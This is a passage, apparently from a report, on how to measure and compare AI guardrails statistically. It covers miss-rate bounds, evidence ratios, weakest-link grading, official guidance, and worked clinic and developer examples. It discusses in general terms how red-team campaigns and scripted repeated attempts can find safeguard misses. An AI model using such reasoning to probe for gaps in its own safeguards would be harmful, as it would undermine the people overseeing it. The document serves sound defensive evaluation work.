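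F is a failure, such as a harmful draft from the main model, H is harm that follows despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. A guardrail comparison provides evidence about only part of the middle factor. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a technical failure, for example when someone misuses a service that works as intended.

For a release decision, the company needs an upper bound on harm. The simplest case is a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

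p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time. A service with 10,000 unsafe requests a month could still miss up to 10 of them on average. Many published tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a bound of 0.57% for a clean result on AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts.

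The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts consist of ten variants each of 300 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves about 1,580 effective trials and a bound of about 0.19%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering instead. A run with no failures has no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to take a value from another test or assume one.

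The bound applies only to the kind of prompts in the test, so a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the test prompts can be linked to the deployed service's traffic. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within each set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That is unsurprising for sets of attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. At a miss rate of 0.1%, even random attempts would succeed after about 1,000 tries on average, which a script can make in an afternoon.

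### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur also works out the most that a clean result can do to change someone's mind. Suppose the miss rate is either p, which is too high, or a fraction r of p, which is acceptable. After n independent trials without a miss, the odds in favor of the higher rate change by the factor

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Take the 3,000 clean trials, a rate of 0.1% as too high and half that as acceptable:

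Λ = (0.999 / 0.9995)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Someone who began with even odds would now give the higher rate an 18% chance (0.22 / 1.22). For rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%, Λ is 0.985 and the chance falls only from 50% to 49.6%. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot make them more informative. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000 and the lower rate is half of it.

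The ceiling depends on which two rates are compared. If the acceptable alternative is a service that never fails, r is zero and Λ for the 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, the same 5% as in the rule of three. A tester who quotes Λ therefore has to give both rates.

How small Λ should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a company considers releasing an unsafe service 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and before testing thinks the service is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It then needs a Λ no higher than 0.01. Reaching that takes 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

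A single miss can still be evidence of a lower miss rate. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, one miss in 520 prompts favors 0.5%, because a 1% rate would produce about five. Kaur adds that a reproducible harmful output shows that the service can produce it, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose a red team's full campaign would break an unsafe service 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then gives Λ = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11, as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. But if the team would break the acceptable service 85% of the time, Λ is only 0.67. To measure the actual rates, testers would have to run the same campaign against services already known to be unsafe and acceptable. Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a check.

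### Narrowing a claim to its weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for claims that rest on several kinds of evidence. They grade each kind the claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and give the claim the lowest of those grades. In one of their examples, an AI agent performs well on a set of simulated websites and tools. The records are complete and other people can repeat the test, so both of these get strong grades. But nobody has tested whether the agent stays within its permissions on real accounts, so the grade for the claim "this agent is safe on real accounts" is absent, and more simulated tasks would not raise it. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools.

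The rule prevents a tester from compensating for missing evidence with more of the evidence that is easy to collect. It doesn't give a probability of safety, though, and a claim can be false even if every kind of evidence gets a strong grade. The result also depends on the grader's judgment. Singh and colleagues graded their own examples, and a vendor could improve its result by leaving an inconvenient kind of evidence off the list. Singh and colleagues forbid such omissions, but only an outside reviewer could enforce the ban.

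### What official guidance covers

Government bodies have published guidance on testing both models and whole systems, but little of it concerns comparisons between guardrails.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes practices for testing language models and agents, and acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists comparability and external validity (whether results hold in real use) among the draft's design principles, and supports the draft's advice to qualify claims. In August, NIST released a draft on whole systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage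 method for organizations to build assessments around their own objectives.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closest to addressing the choice between harmonized and as-deployed tests. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to always score outputs the same way, but to base how strictly they standardize prompts and settings on what they want to learn. Safeguard testing is outside the document's scope, so applying this advice to guardrails extends it.

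*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that frontier AI developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of their models. This definition covers a developer's own guardrail but not one that a customer adds. The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. The institute also published an example safety case, introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that replaces account bans with a time penalty.

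The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, "and not AI systems" (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025). Developers who sign must still test models in ways that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected context of use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

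### A clinic chooses a guardrail

Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. It has no guardrail yet and is considering two at similar prices, a hosted one (H) and a local one (L). Nurses read all 60,000 messages patients sent last year and marked 300 as dangerous to answer automatically, such as questions about how many pills would be fatal.

Before testing, the clinic writes down its claim that one of the products would stop more of these messages without blocking more than 2% of harmless ones. It then checks each vendor's privacy terms and supported languages. It would drop a product that failed, but both pass. A staff member spends four hours setting up each product, using older messages for practice.

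The clinic runs the false-alarm test next because harmless messages are plentiful. Of 2,000 randomly chosen harmless messages, H flags 22 (1.1%) and L flags 26 (1.3%). The 95% upper bounds are 1.6% and 1.8%, so both products meet the limit and remain in the comparison. If only one had met it, the clinic would have stopped comparing and tested only that product.

Then both products screen the 300 dangerous messages. If a product times out, the assistant withholds its answer and shows the nurses' phone number, so the clinic counts a timeout as a flag in both tests.

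| | L flags | L does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H flags | 228 | 36 | 264 |
| H does not flag | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 246 | 54 | 300 |

H has a recall of 88% and L has 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 percentage points. The clinic chooses H. It does not plan to modify either guard model, so it does not need a harmonized test.

Releasing the assistant is a separate decision. The clinic's director has set a limit of one harmful answer to a dangerous message per year. Staff send the 36 messages that H missed to the assistant, which answers 32 safely and four harmfully. Four in 300 is 1.3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%. At 300 dangerous messages a year, the clinic should expect about four harmful answers and cannot rule out nine.

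The assistant fails the test. To show that a corrected version meets the limit of one in 300, the clinic would need about 900 dangerous messages in a row without a harmful answer, and it would take three years to receive that many. The clinic also has no evidence on how often the assistant gives wrong medical advice to harmless questions. Under the weakest-link rule, the grade for "safe for patients" is therefore "absent", even though the evidence on H is good.

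The clinic decides that the assistant may draft replies but that a nurse must approve each one. The researchers behind Princeton University's comment draw the same distinction, noting that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone. The clinic will have to check that nurses catch the bad drafts. Its final claim reads:

> We tested H and L on 300 dangerous and 2,000 harmless messages from last year's patients. H flagged 88% of the dangerous messages and 1.1% of the harmless ones, while L flagged 82% and 1.3%. We chose H for messages like these. Our tests do not show that the assistant can safely answer patients without a nurse.

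### A developer considers a replacement

A second hypothetical company already has a guard model in its pipeline, behind a hosted main model whose provider also filters requests. Switching to a newly released guard model would take several weeks, so the company wants at least 20 fewer unsafe requests per 1,000 to get through the whole service. It runs the tests from cheapest to most expensive, with a stopping rule for each.

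| Test | Keep the current model if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both guard models on 1,000 unsafe texts, each set to flag 1% of safe texts | The new model leads by less than 2 points | Current 78%, new 86% |
| The same texts, under the pipeline's time limit | The lead falls below 2 points and engineers cannot restore it | Current 78%, new 81% |
| The whole service on 1,000 unsafe requests | The new model stops fewer than 20 extra requests | 90 get through with the current model, 75 with the new one |
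| A live test that assigns users at random | Complaints or missed threats increase | Not run |

The harmonized test shows that the new model recognizes harm better. However, it is also slower, and under the pipeline's time limit it times out on 6% of requests, which then go through unchecked. This lowers its recall from 86% to about 81% (0.86 × 0.94). That would still pass, but engineers find that a slightly longer limit reduces timeouts to 1% and raises recall to 85%, so they keep the longer limit for the next test.

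To test the whole service, the developer first gets the provider's permission to send unsafe requests. The provider's filter and the main model stop 800 of the 1,000 requests on their own. Of the other 200, the current guard model stops 110 and the new one stops 125. The new model's lead is 7 points in the pipeline but only 1.5 points in the service, because most of its extra catches are requests that the provider's filter or the main model would have stopped anyway.

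The developer keeps the current model and cancels the live test. The two guard models disagreed on 39 of the 200 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 27 requests per 1,000. A gain of 20 remains possible, but the developer's rule depends on the best estimate, which is 15. The final claim reads:

> With each guard model set to flag 1% of safe texts, the new model flagged 86% of unsafe texts and the current one flagged 78%. In our service, the new model would stop about 15 more unsafe requests per 1,000, fewer than the 20 we require. We will repeat the test if the provider changes its filter or its model.

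If a provider relaxed its filter, the guard model would have more to catch, and the switch might then be worthwhile.

### What a comparison must report

In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts for both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can mislead if they use the wrong unit. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate per answer.

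A guardrail comparison should report:

- the claim, and whether the testers wrote it down before or after they had the results
- the settings they made equal and those they left as deployed, with versions and dates
- the source of the texts, who labeled them, and how many share a template
- the number of safe and unsafe texts, how many of each every guardrail flagged, and how often the guardrails disagreed
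- the number of truncated inputs, timeouts, provider blocks and unreadable verdicts for each guardrail, and the rule for counting them
- who set up each guardrail, how long they spent on it, and who paid for the test
- for a release claim, the limit on harm, the upper bound from the test, and the routes to harm that nobody tested
- the changes that would make a new test necessary
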